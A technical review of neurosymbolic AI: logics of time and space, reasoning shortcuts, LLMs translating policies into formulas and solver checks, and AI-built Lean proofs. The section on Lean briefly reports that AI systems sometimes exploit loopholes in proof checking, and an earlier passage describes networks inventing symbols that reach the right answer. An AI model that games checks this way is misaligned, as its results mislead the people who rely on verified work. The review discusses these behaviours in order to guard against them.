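If time is continuous and formulas can require something to happen *exactly* two seconds later, no program can decide for every formula whether it is satisfiable, as Alur and Henzinger proved in the early 1990s. Because any number of events can fit into one second of continuous time, a formula can use the events of one second to encode a computer's memory and require the next second to repeat them exactly, apart from one step of calculation. A program that could decide satisfiability could therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible.

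Giving up exact time limits makes the problem decidable again. Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed in 1996 that if every time limit is a proper interval, such as "between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds later", a program can always find the answer, though it may need exponential memory. Measuring time in whole clock ticks also works and needs a similar amount of memory. In 2005, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that the version with exact time limits is decidable for finite sequences of time-stamped events, but the worst-case computation grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

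These results are about whether any possible drive could satisfy a set of rules. Checking whether one recorded drive satisfies them is far easier, even in the undecidable logics. A manufacturer can therefore monitor every car on the road for violations and still have no general method for finding out whether the rules are contradictory.

### Regions of space

The best-known spatial counterpart of Allen's relations is RCC-8, which Randell, Cui and Cohn published in 1992. It defines eight relations, exactly one of which holds between any two regions. The regions may be disconnected, touch only at their boundaries, partly overlap, or be equal. The first may also lie inside the second, either touching its boundary or not, and two inverse relations cover the cases where the second lies inside the first.

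Spatial relations can be combined in the same way as temporal ones. If a pedestrian stands inside a crossing without touching its edge, and the crossing is part of the road, then the pedestrian is inside the road. Lee and colleagues describe work on microscope images of human cancer cells, in which the rule that a nucleus must lie properly inside a cell helped correct errors in the outlines that software had drawn.

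RCC-8 leaves out distance, shape and direction. A pedestrian one metre from the car and another a hundred metres away are both "disconnected" from it. Other languages fill some of these gaps, such as OPRA, which gives each object a position and a heading and divides the directions around it into numbered sectors. But each language covers its own aspect of space, and a developer who needs several has to work out how they interact.

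"Near" is harder because people don't agree on where it ends. If moving an object one centimetre farther away never stops it from being near, then repeating the step makes everything near. A definition such as "within 10 metres" prevents this, but it puts 9.99 and 10.01 metres in different categories. The right threshold also depends on context, since 10 metres is far away in a car park and dangerously close on a motorway. Signal temporal logic can express any of these definitions but can't determine which one is right.

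The computational difficulty is similar to that for time. RCC-8 has 256 sets of relations, and checking whether statements are consistent is NP-complete when they can use any of these sets. Renz and Nebel found in 1999 that there is always a fast way to check consistency when the statements use only a particular 148 of the sets, which include the eight single relations.

Describing traffic requires both spatial and temporal logic, since the regions move. In 2005, David Gabelaia and colleagues studied combinations of spatial and temporal logics that were each at most PSPACE-complete. The combinations ranged from NP-complete to undecidable. The complexity depends on how freely regions may change and on how formulas may refer to the changes. If formulas only compare regions at the same moment, for instance to state that the car and the pedestrian are disconnected at every step, reasoning in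 LTL combined with RCC-8 is no harder than in LTL alone. Reasoning can become much harder if formulas may join up a region's positions at different moments, such as all the space that the car will ever occupy. A planner needs this to state that the car's future path avoids the place where a child is standing now.

Continuous movement also follows rules. A cyclist can't get from outside a lane to inside it without first touching its edge and then partly overlapping it. But a camera that takes ten images per second may miss both stages, because a cyclist at 8 metres per second moves 80 centimetres between images. The rule can therefore be false in the recording even though it is always true on the street.

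### Turning positions into symbols

All these logics assume that somebody has already decided which symbols are true. In one experiment, Manginas and colleagues used videos of pairs of people from the CAVIAR collection and had their system label each image as "meeting", "moving" or neither. The network recognised whether each person was walking, running, active or inactive. Two people counted as "close" if the distance between the boxes drawn around them was within a fixed cut-off. A pair just beyond the cut-off counted as apart, and the automaton had no information about how narrow the margin was.

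Exact relations work poorly with measured positions. Seven of Allen's thirteen relations require two moments to coincide exactly, and four of the eight in RCC-8 require two boundaries to touch or coincide. If a network reports the end of the braking one frame too early, "meets" becomes "precedes", and the conclusion about the red light no longer follows. Developers can treat small gaps as zero, but then they have to choose another cut-off.

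Labels can also change from one image to the next when the actual distance hasn't changed. Suppose a person stays 10 metres from the car, "close" means less than 10 metres, and each measurement is off by up to 30 centimetres in either direction. The label will be true in about half the images. If the errors are independent, a rule that makes the car brake after three "close" images in a row will apply to only about one in eight sets of three.

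A common fix is to use two cut-offs, so that "close" becomes true below 10 metres and false again only above 11. For detections without a distance, a developer can require a pedestrian to appear in three of the last five images. At ten images per second, this delays the car's reaction by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car going 50 kilometres per hour travels almost three metres. Neither fix helps much against errors that persist. If low sun hides a pedestrian in one image, it will probably hide them in the next, but the automaton's calculation assumes that the two images are independent evidence.

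People find these boundaries difficult too. On CAVIAR, the logic's start and end points for events differed from the human annotators'. Manginas and colleagues therefore trained and tested on labels that the automaton had produced from the correct activities. This is a reasonable way to test learning, but their scores measure agreement with the rule for "meeting", and people might judge some of those meetings differently.

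### Learning symbols from rewards

An agent in a game gets even less guidance, since nobody labels what it sees. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) placed an agent in a grid inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. One task might be to visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order. The agent receives this task as a temporal formula, but it doesn't know what any of the items looks like.

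The method turns the formula into an automaton and gives each state a reward, which is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal. A network estimates which symbol applies to the agent's current image or position, and the automaton updates the probabilities of its states, much as in the tired-driver example. These probabilities give a predicted reward. Every 120 episodes, training adjusts the network so that the predicted rewards fit the ones the agent received. From the estimated state, the agent can also tell how much of the task it has done, which a single image can't show.

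In the experiments, agents trained this way earned almost as much reward as agents that could recognise every item from the start, especially when they received their position as coordinates. Agents that had a recurrent network for memory but no access to the formula generally did much worse. So the temporal knowledge helped, even though the agents were not given the meanings of its symbols.

However, the reward doesn't show which item is which. If the agent may visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order, the reward after the first visit is the same whichever it visits. A network that swaps the two labels therefore still predicts every reward correctly. This is a reasoning shortcut, and more play won't remove it.

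Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that counts how many readings of the symbols always produce the right rewards. With five symbols, including "empty cell", there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible readings. The counts in the table include the correct reading.

| Task | Readings that fit every reward |
|---|---|
| Visit *a* and *b* in any order | 54 |
| Visit *a*, then *b* | 27 |
| Visit *a*, *b* and *c* in any order | 24 |
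| Visit *a* and *b*, and avoid *c* and *d* | 8 |
| Visit *a*, then *b*, and also *c* at any time | 4 |
| Visit *a*, then *b*, and avoid *c* | 4 |

The first number, 54, is the product of two counts. The symbols *a* and *b* can keep their meanings or swap them, which gives 2 options. Each of the other three symbols can stand for any of those three, which gives 3³ = 27 options. Requiring *a* before *b* rules out the swap and leaves 27 combinations. Order in time can therefore help a network learn the right meanings, provided the task depends on that order.

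Umili and colleagues describe these counts as relatively low, while the overview by Marconato and colleagues calls the number of shortcuts extremely high. Both descriptions are defensible, since 54 is under 2% of all readings but 53 of the 54 are wrong. The overview adds that the shortcuts do no harm in a single task because they only rename concepts and never merge those that matter. This is true of the items to be visited, but when the agent must avoid both *c* and *d*, half of the eight readings merge the two.

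The harm appears when the agent gets a new task, as with the car's concepts reused in an ambulance. An agent that has swapped the names "pickaxe" and "gem" will fetch the gem and avoid the pickaxe when told to do the reverse. The counting algorithm takes about a second at most for these tasks, while trying every reading takes several minutes.

### When the logic helps on benchmarks

The tired-driver rule belongs to a set of synthetic driving tests in which pairs of emojis stand for the concepts. Manginas and colleagues trained their system using only labels for whether each whole sequence obeyed the rule. With sequences of 30 images, it judged 94% to 100% of test sequences correctly on three rules of increasing complexity. A rival system that processed similar automata with fuzzy logic scored 98% on the simplest rule, 55% on the second and 50% on the third, which is no better than guessing.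 The specialised automaton system also trained faster than DeepProbLog. One training step on a single sequence of 15 images took it 0.02 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for DeepProbLog.

On the CAVIAR video, the automaton system reached an F1 score of 0.85 at its best setting. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 0.78 with ten times as many parameters. This is weak evidence that the logic helped, because the data contain only eight training and three test sequences, and the scores varied by 0.14 to 0.20 between runs.

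LTLZinc tests more complicated rules, and its results vary much more. Lorello and colleagues built six tasks from images of digits and clothes. In each task, a system must decide whether a sequence of 10 to 20 steps obeys a temporal rule. An image network first recognises the items. A second component checks conditions at each step, such as whether two digits have the same sum as two others, and a third keeps track of the automaton's state. Either of the last two components can be symbolic or neural. The table shows the share of test sequences that the best system of each kind judged correctly, where guessing would give about 0.50. The symbolic conditions all use the Scallop framework.

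| Rule | Both symbolic | Symbolic conditions, neural tracking | Both neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One comparison always matches another two steps later | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 2. Three comparisons in a row always lead to a match | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3. A sum condition holds until three digits differ | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4. As rule 3, with clothes for two of the digits | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
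| 5. Two sums are equal at every other step | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 6. Two different sum conditions alternate | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The fully symbolic systems received the correct automaton, so they had nothing to learn about time. They were clearly the best on rules 3 and 4 and close to guessing on rules 1 and 6. The form of the rules probably explains part of this. Rules 1 and 2 contain "always", so a single misread image can make the automaton permanently reject a correct sequence. Under rules 3 and 4, the automaton can accept a sequence early, and later misreadings make no difference. The results on longer sequences fit this explanation. With 50 to 100 steps, the fully symbolic score on rule 2 fell from 0.71 to 0.57, while on rule 3 it stayed at about 0.95.

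Rule 5 is the strict alternation that is easy to state in LTL. On the longer sequences, a fully symbolic system recognised 99% of the images and 99% of the conditions correctly but judged only 54% of the sequences correctly, because small errors compound over many steps. A neural tracker trained on imperfect inputs and the correct states reached 93% with the same type of symbolic conditions. It presumably learned to tolerate the occasional wrong condition, which an exact automaton can't do. But each test used only 40 sequences, and many training runs on rules 5 and 6 failed completely, so small differences in the table mean little.

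Shortcuts in calculating probabilities cause further errors. In an example from Lorello and colleagues, the automaton changes state if two conditions both fail, and the conditions share some of the same images. The true probability of this change is 0.03. Multiplying the exact probabilities of the two failures gives about 0.018, because it ignores the shared images. If the system also keeps only the most probable explanation for each condition, as Scallop did in these tests, the result is 0.408, so the automaton would treat a very unlikely change of state as almost as likely as not.

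Spatial logic has achieved a perfect score at all ten difficulty levels of StepGame, a benchmark of short texts describing the relative positions of objects. Each question concerns two objects that may be up to ten statements apart. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) matched each sentence to a known template and used a logic program to add up the positions. GPT-4 on its own fell from 100% with one statement to 25% with ten, although those tests used only 20 questions per level and the model is now several generations old.

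The perfect score depends on the assumption that all distances are equal. Suppose A is to the upper right of B, and B is to the left of C. The program treats each statement as one step on a grid, so A is one step right and one up from B, and B is one step left of C. The steps right and left cancel, so A is directly above C. In a real room, A could also be to the upper left or upper right of C, because the statements don't give distances. Equal steps allow only one answer, and the benchmark's answers fit the same grid.

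Li and colleagues also had to repair the benchmark first. Of its 214 sentence templates, 14 described the wrong relation, for instance by placing the second object to the right of the first when the answer key placed it to the left. These errors affected 8% of the one-statement questions and 54% of the ten-statement ones, even without distracting sentences, so earlier systems had lost points for reasoning correctly from the text.

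### Facts that nobody wrote down

Lee and colleagues contrast two rules for a driver who accelerates faster than the vehicle directly ahead. Under the first, the driver will overtake it, and under the second, the driver will bump into it. Both rules are well-formed, and a solver will accept either. The second describes what happens if both vehicles stay in the same lane, but the solver can only take this into account if somebody has stated that two cars cannot occupy the same space.

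Lee and colleagues also describe a system that labels satellite images using RCC-8. A neural network first assigns each area a type, such as building or water. A reasoner then examines the areas that the network got wrong, looks at how they touch their neighbours, and passes likely explanations back to the network as extra image channels. If a dark area touches a tall building, the reasoner concludes it is a shadow. They acknowledge that it would conclude the same about dark water beside the building.

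Neither a more expressive logic nor a faster solver would correct this by itself. A developer could add a concept for whether the area lies on the side away from the sun, and the rule would then exclude much of the water. The extra condition is short and takes almost no computation to check, but somebody has to realise that tall buildings sometimes stand beside water.

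## Language models that write the logic

In many newer neurosymbolic systems, a language model rather than a person translates a question, a company policy or a theorem into formulas, and a solver or proof checker does the deduction. This speeds up what used to be the slowest step in building a rule-based system, and the deduction stays exact. But the formulas now come from a model that learned from text, and no later step compares them with the original sentence.

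### One sentence, from text to verdict

Take an airline policy of a single sentence: "If we cancel your flight, you get a refund unless you accept another flight." One faithful formula needs three yes-or-no statements:

$$\text{cancelled} \rightarrow (\text{refund} \leftrightarrow \lnot\,\text{accepted})$$

A passenger tells the airline's chatbot that the airline cancelled her flight and that she accepted another one. The chatbot promises her a refund. To check the promise, a language model translates her message into the facts "cancelled" and "accepted", and the solver checks whether the rule, the facts and "refund" can all be true together. They cannot, so the promise contradicts the policy and the system can block it.

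Now suppose the language model had read "unless" as "and":

$$(\text{cancelled} \land \text{accepted}) \rightarrow \text{refund}$$

This time the solver finds that the rule, the facts and "no refund" can't all be true, which proves that the passenger gets her money back under that rule. The proof is valid, but it relies on a rule that misstates the airline's policy.

A missing background fact can cause the same problem even when the rule is right. Suppose the passenger writes that she flew home on the evening service instead. The language model records "cancelled" and "took evening service", but no formula states that taking the evening service means accepting another flight. A solver that leaves unknown facts open will report that the refund is undecided. Many logic programs instead treat whatever they cannot derive as false, so they would conclude that she accepted no other flight and grant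 the refund.

| Translation | What goes wrong | Result for this passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Nothing | No refund |
| Missing bracket | The formula does not parse | Error message |
| "Unless" read as "and" | The formula has another meaning | Refund, with a proof |
| No link from "evening service" to "accepted" | Common knowledge is missing | Undecided, or refund |

Even the faithful formula depended on how the sentence was read. A strict reader could take the sentence to promise refunds to people who decline another flight, without settling whether anyone else gets one. The solver would then return "undecided" for the chatbot's promise, and only the airline can settle which reading it meant.

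### Formulas that fail, and formulas that fail quietly

Three systems from 2023 established this approach. Logic-LM, described earlier, picks a solver to suit the problem and uses the solver's error messages to revise the formulas. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, translates problems into first-order logic for a theorem prover. It samples several translations from one model and takes a majority vote over the prover's answers. SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, has the language model write a problem as constraints, which a solver then solves.

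All three need formulas that the solver can read, and these are hard to produce from difficult text. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports that researchers at Amazon later ran two of the systems on questions about written policies. Logic-LM failed to formalise the content in 1,149 of 1,689 attempts, and LINC failed in 696. These failures are at least visible, so a person or another system can take over.

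A formula that runs but has the wrong meaning gives no such warning. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied formulas that return the same verdict as a reference translation but aren't logically equivalent to it. Their simplest example reverses a "greater than" sign. The solver can satisfy both versions, so it reports "satisfiable" for each. Similarly, neither of the two refund formulas settles whether a passenger whose flight left as planned gets a refund, so a test with that passenger would pass the wrong formula.

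Of the 950 machine translations in the main test set, 260 (27%) had this fault and would have passed a check of the verdict alone. This isn't an overall error rate, because the set leaves out formulas that fail to parse or that the solver can't handle. The figure also counts any departure from the reference as a fault, although a reference can itself miss the text's intended meaning.

Missing common knowledge is harder to count, because nobody has a list of what a text leaves out. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, which describes a system for detecting fallacies, treats implicit background knowledge as one of the main difficulties of translation. Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the same document. Amazon's researchers formalised an airline's refund policy that first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then later lists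 exceptions. The language model wrote the opening statement as a rule without exceptions, so for a passenger whom the airline had refused to board, one rule denied the refund and another granted it. The software reported the contradiction. If the model had left out the exception altogether, the rules would have been consistent and the passenger would have been wrongly denied a refund.

### Rules and symbols fitted to the answer

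Developers often improve formal rules by testing them on cases with known answers. A prompt from *SCOPE* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into programs, gives a language model the cases that the current rules got wrong, along with the expected answers and sometimes the reasons for them. The model must propose a fix that does not change any answer that was already right. This method can only protect against errors that the cases reveal. For example, suppose an airline's policy gives refunds for cancelled flights unless the passenger accepts another flight. If no passenger in the labelled cases accepted one, a rule that refunds every cancelled flight would fit all the cases despite omitting the exception.

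The reasoning shortcuts described in earlier sections arise when the rules are fixed and the system learns incorrect concepts that still produce the correct labels. When a language model writes the logic, the rules themselves can be incorrect and still produce the correct answers. Both can happen because the answers don't fully determine the concepts or the rules.

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, use the term *symbol hallucination* for when a network outputs symbols that aren't in its input but lead the program to the correct answer. They observed it in networks trained through a fixed program, including ones that read text. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and cases in which the program is faulty, so that only a wrong symbol can produce the right answer. In one example, the task was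 to work out how people in a short story were related. A prompted language model extracted the relationships correctly, but the program had too few rules to reach the answer. The trained network output a relationship that wasn't in the story, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then answered correctly.

To measure the effect, they examined questions that the trained system answered correctly and a system using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered incorrectly. The trained system had found the true symbols in none of these cases for the family stories, 14% for images of geometric objects, and 16% for photographs of leaves. This shows that a higher score can come from reading the input less accurately. The percentages don't measure how often the trained system hallucinates overall, because they cover only questions on which it did better. Paid volunteers judged the symbols for the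 leaves, and their agreement was low, especially on texture.

Stein and colleagues conclude that developers should prompt large pretrained models to read the input instead of training small networks through a program. This removes the pressure to invent symbols during training, but tuning the prompt or the rules until the test answers are correct brings it back.

### What "99% soundness" measures

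Amazon sells this arrangement as a service called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy, and language models translate it into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If all three translations agree, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

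An and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a park's admission fees. A pensioner with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit in the low season, and it says no. Admission with the ordinary senior discount is $35.75, but the solver found that she could get in for about $35.34 by buying credits at a reduced price. Two Claude models of the time had judged the chatbot's answer correct.

The service's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%. In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. Amazon defines the word differently, as the share of all decisions that are *not* wrong approvals:

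$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Amazon's researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the service approves. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about public policy documents, 377 of them valid, and ran each pair three times. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

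| System | Soundness (%) | Recall (%) | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4 | 28.0 | 317 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 99.2 | 16.9 | 191 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Amazon, all three agree | 99.4 | 14.9 | 169 | 10 | 5.6 |
| LINC | 99.9 | 6.6 | 75 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0 | 18.6 | 210 | 33 | 13.6 |

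When all three translations agreed, the service approved 179 answers and was wrong about 10 of them, or one in 18. A customer would be wrong to read "99.4%" as the chance that an approved answer is correct. Amazon prefers its measure because operators want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but the result depends on how many invalid answers the chatbot produces. A service that approved everything would have scored 67% in this test, where a third of the answers were invalid, and would score 99% with a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

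The service also rejected or deferred 85% of the valid answers. Amazon considers this acceptable for banks and hospitals, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a referral to a human agent. The test used rules that no expert had corrected, so a customer who has an expert correct them might get better results. But the researchers made most of the invalid answers mechanically, such as by deleting a condition, and they note that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes.

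Some products use formalised rules without any such check. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) uses Amazon's service to translate accounting standards into formulas, such as the definition of return on assets, then puts these rules into the prompt of a language model that answers financial questions. Another language model judged 94.7% of the answers factually correct, up from 90.4% without the rules. No solver checked the answers, despite the word "Verified" in the system's full name. The improvement may well be real, but it is evidence that reminding a model of the rules helps, and rules in plain English could help just as much.

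### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to send the solver's error message back to the language model and ask for a correction. This works well for broken syntax. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett allowed up to five attempts per formula, which they found was enough to get one that parsed. Error messages can't help with formulas that run but mean the wrong thing, because these formulas don't produce any. Singh and colleagues point out that if a correct and a wrong formula have the same verdict, any score computed from the verdict alone must be the same for both.

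Feedback from a verifier can also improve the translator itself. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a model that translates requirements into temporal logic and receives rewards from a symbolic verifier during training. This training produced translations that matched the intended meaning over 30% more often, in relative terms, than ordinary training on examples did.

#### Comparing several translations

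Independent translations are useful because two models rarely make the same random error, and a solver can determine exactly whether two formulas are equivalent. In Amazon's test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Most of this gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers, since correct approvals also fell from 317 to 169, and the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%.

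Agreement between models is weak evidence when the text is ambiguous, because every model may choose the same popular reading. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses the policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might take this to require any valid credential, certificates from both sides of the connection, those certificates plus a signed token, or those certificates plus an approved network address. Each reading produces a different formula, and a vote would pick whichever came up most often.

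Their method accounts for which errors matter in the intended use. A company that enforces the policy needs a formula at least as strict as the policy, so that nothing forbidden gets through. A customer who relies on the policy needs a formula that assumes no more than the policy guarantees. A solver sorts the candidate formulas from strict to lenient. A language model then decides, one step at a time, whether the extra cases that the next formula admits satisfy the policy.

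If the current candidate requires a certificate and a token, dropping the token would admit requests that have only a certificate. For a service that handles card payments under a standard requiring proof of payment-specific authorisation, the answer should be no, and the search stops there. Only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through, since a mistaken "no" leaves the rule stricter than it needs to be.

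Experts judged 20 security statements from Amazon's cloud service. Voting for the largest group of equivalent formulas chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases, and asking a language model to pick the most consistent candidate did so in 10%. The new method made no unsafe choices. Without the sorting, the same language model made unsafe choices in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. But on another 152 statements, the new method chose at least three unsafe formulas, and there may be more because inspectors checked only cases that a language model had flagged.

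*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a stricter filter. It uses fixed linguistic rules to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and certifies a formula only if the formula is equivalent to one of those readings. Otherwise it rejects the formula or abstains. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the rules, and for an ambiguous sentence the filter may certify a reading that nobody intended.

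#### Translating back into language

Amrollahi and colleagues have a language model formalise a rule, translate the formula back into English, and then formalise that English again. If the two formulas differ, one of the three steps went wrong. They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two formulas matched for between 45% and 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code.

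When the formulas differed, a language model looked for the faulty step, and the system repaired it. GPT-5.2 did this poorly. It attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of attempts on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, largely because of the prompt's instruction to examine that step first. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement between the formulas rose to 91% on the traffic rules and 95% on the wildlife rules.

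The repair loop is designed to make the two formulas agree, but both can still have the wrong meaning. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it, and so will the second translation. A separate model compared the English versions with the original law. It found no clear relation, or a contradiction, for about 16% of the rules that passed the round trip and 28% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is correct, but not strong evidence. Both figures are rough because the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

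Some rules were still wrong after every repair attempt, and exceptions were one recurring cause. When a clause that suspends a duty was translated back into English, it became a positive statement, so the second formula had the opposite meaning. This is the same error as in the refund rule with "unless", but the models that made it here were much stronger than those of 2023.

Singh and colleagues compared several ways of distinguishing faithful formulas from wrong ones that give the same verdict. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

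| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Solver verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Back-translation | 0.578 |
| Vote among five translations | 0.863 |
| Language model trained on solver-checked examples | 0.961 |

The back-translation score comes from a smaller set of 488 formulas, so the comparison isn't exact, but the score is poor for a method that its developers found informative. The trained model is the researchers' own, and its high score is for matching a reference formula. The researchers also asked a panel of language models which formulas captured the meaning of the text in a set of disputed cases. The trained model scored only 0.679 against the panel's majority, while an ordinary language-model judge scored 0.778. A model can learn to reproduce the reference translator's habits, including its interpretations of ambiguous sentences.

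#### Reading the rules

Of these remedies, only human review can settle what the policy's owner meant. Amazon's researchers tried it on the airline refund policy with 62 test questions. Before the review, the service made two wrong approvals and approved 25% of the valid answers. Afterwards it made no wrong approvals and approved 45.5% of the valid answers. The reviewers had used about two-thirds of the tests during the revision, so the result partly measures how well they fixed known problems. They needed several person-hours for one policy. They also found that the policy didn't make clear whether a passenger who travelled after a five-hour delay could still claim a refund, an ambiguity that better translation could not have resolved.

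A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Amazon displays rules in structured English for people who can't read formulas, and it generates test cases automatically. But reading that many interacting rules carefully is a large job, and a tired reviewer will probably miss the same "unless" clause that the language model missed.

### Why mathematics is the easier case

The strongest evidence for combining language models with exact checkers comes from mathematics. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming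 language for proofs. They also found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains the alternative route they took.

Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. A small team at Anthropic started the project, and dozens of Claude agents then worked together, largely on their own. They needed 11 days and 13 million lines, which DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the project's software, puts at more than five times the size of Lean's main library of proofs. According to Anthropic's technical report, people contributed no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. In ordinary notation it is

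$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all positive whole numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n > 2$$

A reader can compare this line with the theorem in any textbook. Mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and it contains no terms like "authenticated" or "pedestrian". Lean's proof-checking kernel examines every step, so nobody has to read the other 13 million lines to trust the result.

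The structure of a proof also protects against mistranslated intermediate theorems. The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. If an agent misstates an intermediate theorem, the result is either unprovable or a true statement about something else, which may be useless for the next step. The mistake cannot make the final theorem false. A policy has no equivalent of that final theorem. Each of the 1,467 rules is a separate claim about what the company wants, and a wrong rule directly affects a customer's refund.

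The short statement matters more than the size of the proof, but even a short statement depends on its definitions. In the talk *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote the theorem classifying finite simple groups in a few lines of Lean, years before anyone could check the proof. Those lines refer to 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families, each of which needs a correct definition. His version also contained an axiom called "omitted", which he openly used as a placeholder. Lean would accept a proof of any statement using this axiom, so a reader has to check which axioms a finished proof depends on.

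Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, similarly advises testing AI-written code before relying on it, because Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug and AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes. According to the post, nobody had yet run these tests systematically on many recent proofs, including those in an OpenAI release of 722 papers, around 45% of which came with Lean code. Such tests are feasible because the checker is small and its rules are exact.

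The advantage shrinks when the aim is a whole library instead of one theorem. Axiom followed the classification with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line version of a reference work on algebraic geometry. People will build on thousands of its definitions and statements, so all of them have to mean what the text means. Axiom links each one to the corresponding passage, which makes checking easier, but people still have to do it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI translated into Lean, includes a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation and consider AI remarkably good at proving theorems, but they warn that rushing formalisation could cause lasting damage.

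A road scene is harder still because a car's rules apply to whatever its concept extractor reports, whereas a proof can completely define the numbers in Fermat's theorem. This is a problem even for a rule that is about as short as the theorem and that most people would agree with, such as stopping for a red light or a pedestrian.

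## How errors combine across the system

An exact inference layer adds no errors of its own, but it determines how the extractor's errors affect the output. One misread digit makes a long sum wrong, but in a sudoku it often contradicts the rest of the grid, so the system can correct it. The rules also affect which errors the extractor learns to avoid during training, because a misread concept raises the loss only if the rules connect it to a wrong output.

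### Long chains of readings

Suppose a network reads each handwritten digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Adding two 15-digit numbers takes 30 readings, and the probability that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$$

Measured accuracy follows this arithmetic closely. *CTSketch* (2025) presents a fast, approximate inference method and tests it alongside the much slower DeepSoftLog on numbers of up to 100 digits. The table shows the percentage of sums each system got right.

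| Digits per number | Expected at 99% per digit | CTSketch | DeepSoftLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| 15 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 25.6 |

Both systems beat the formula in the last row, but a reader that identifies 99.3% of images correctly would also get about 25% of those sums right. The figures are also rough, because the 10,000 test images make only 50 sums of that length.

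*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a system that learned the rules of addition perfectly from data, so better rules would not have improved its accuracy. All the accuracy it lost on longer numbers came from a digit reader that was right 98.5% of the time. Guaranteeing that the outputs obey the rules doesn't prevent these errors either. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that forces the predicted digits and the predicted total to agree, but with 64 digits to add, the total was still wrong in 47% of cases.

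Errors sometimes cancel, for instance when a network reads one digit 1 too high and another 1 too low. On sums of 1,024 digits, CTSketch read 93.7% of the digits correctly and got 2.7% of the totals right. At that rate, the chance of reading all 1,024 digits correctly is practically zero, so nearly all the correct totals must have come from errors that cancelled.

### When errors come together

Suppose a car must stop if any of 21 hazards is present, and the extractor falsely reports each hazard on 2% of clear roads. If the false alarms are independent, the car stops on 1 − 0.98²¹ ≈ 35% of clear roads, even though a 2% false alarm rate would look excellent for any single hazard.

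Correlation between errors can change both figures greatly. With the same error rate of 1% per digit, the share of 30-digit sums with no error can range from 70%, if no two errors fall in the same sum, to 99%, if errors always occur together. For the car, the share of needless stops can range from 2% to 42%.

Real errors tend to cluster, because fog or a dirty lens affects many concepts at once. Suppose it rains on one drive in ten, and each concept's false alarm rate is 11% in rain and 1% otherwise, which still averages 2%. The car then stops needlessly on 26% of clear roads overall, compared with 35% if the errors were independent. But the rate is 19% in dry weather and 91% in rain, which makes the car nearly unusable when it rains.

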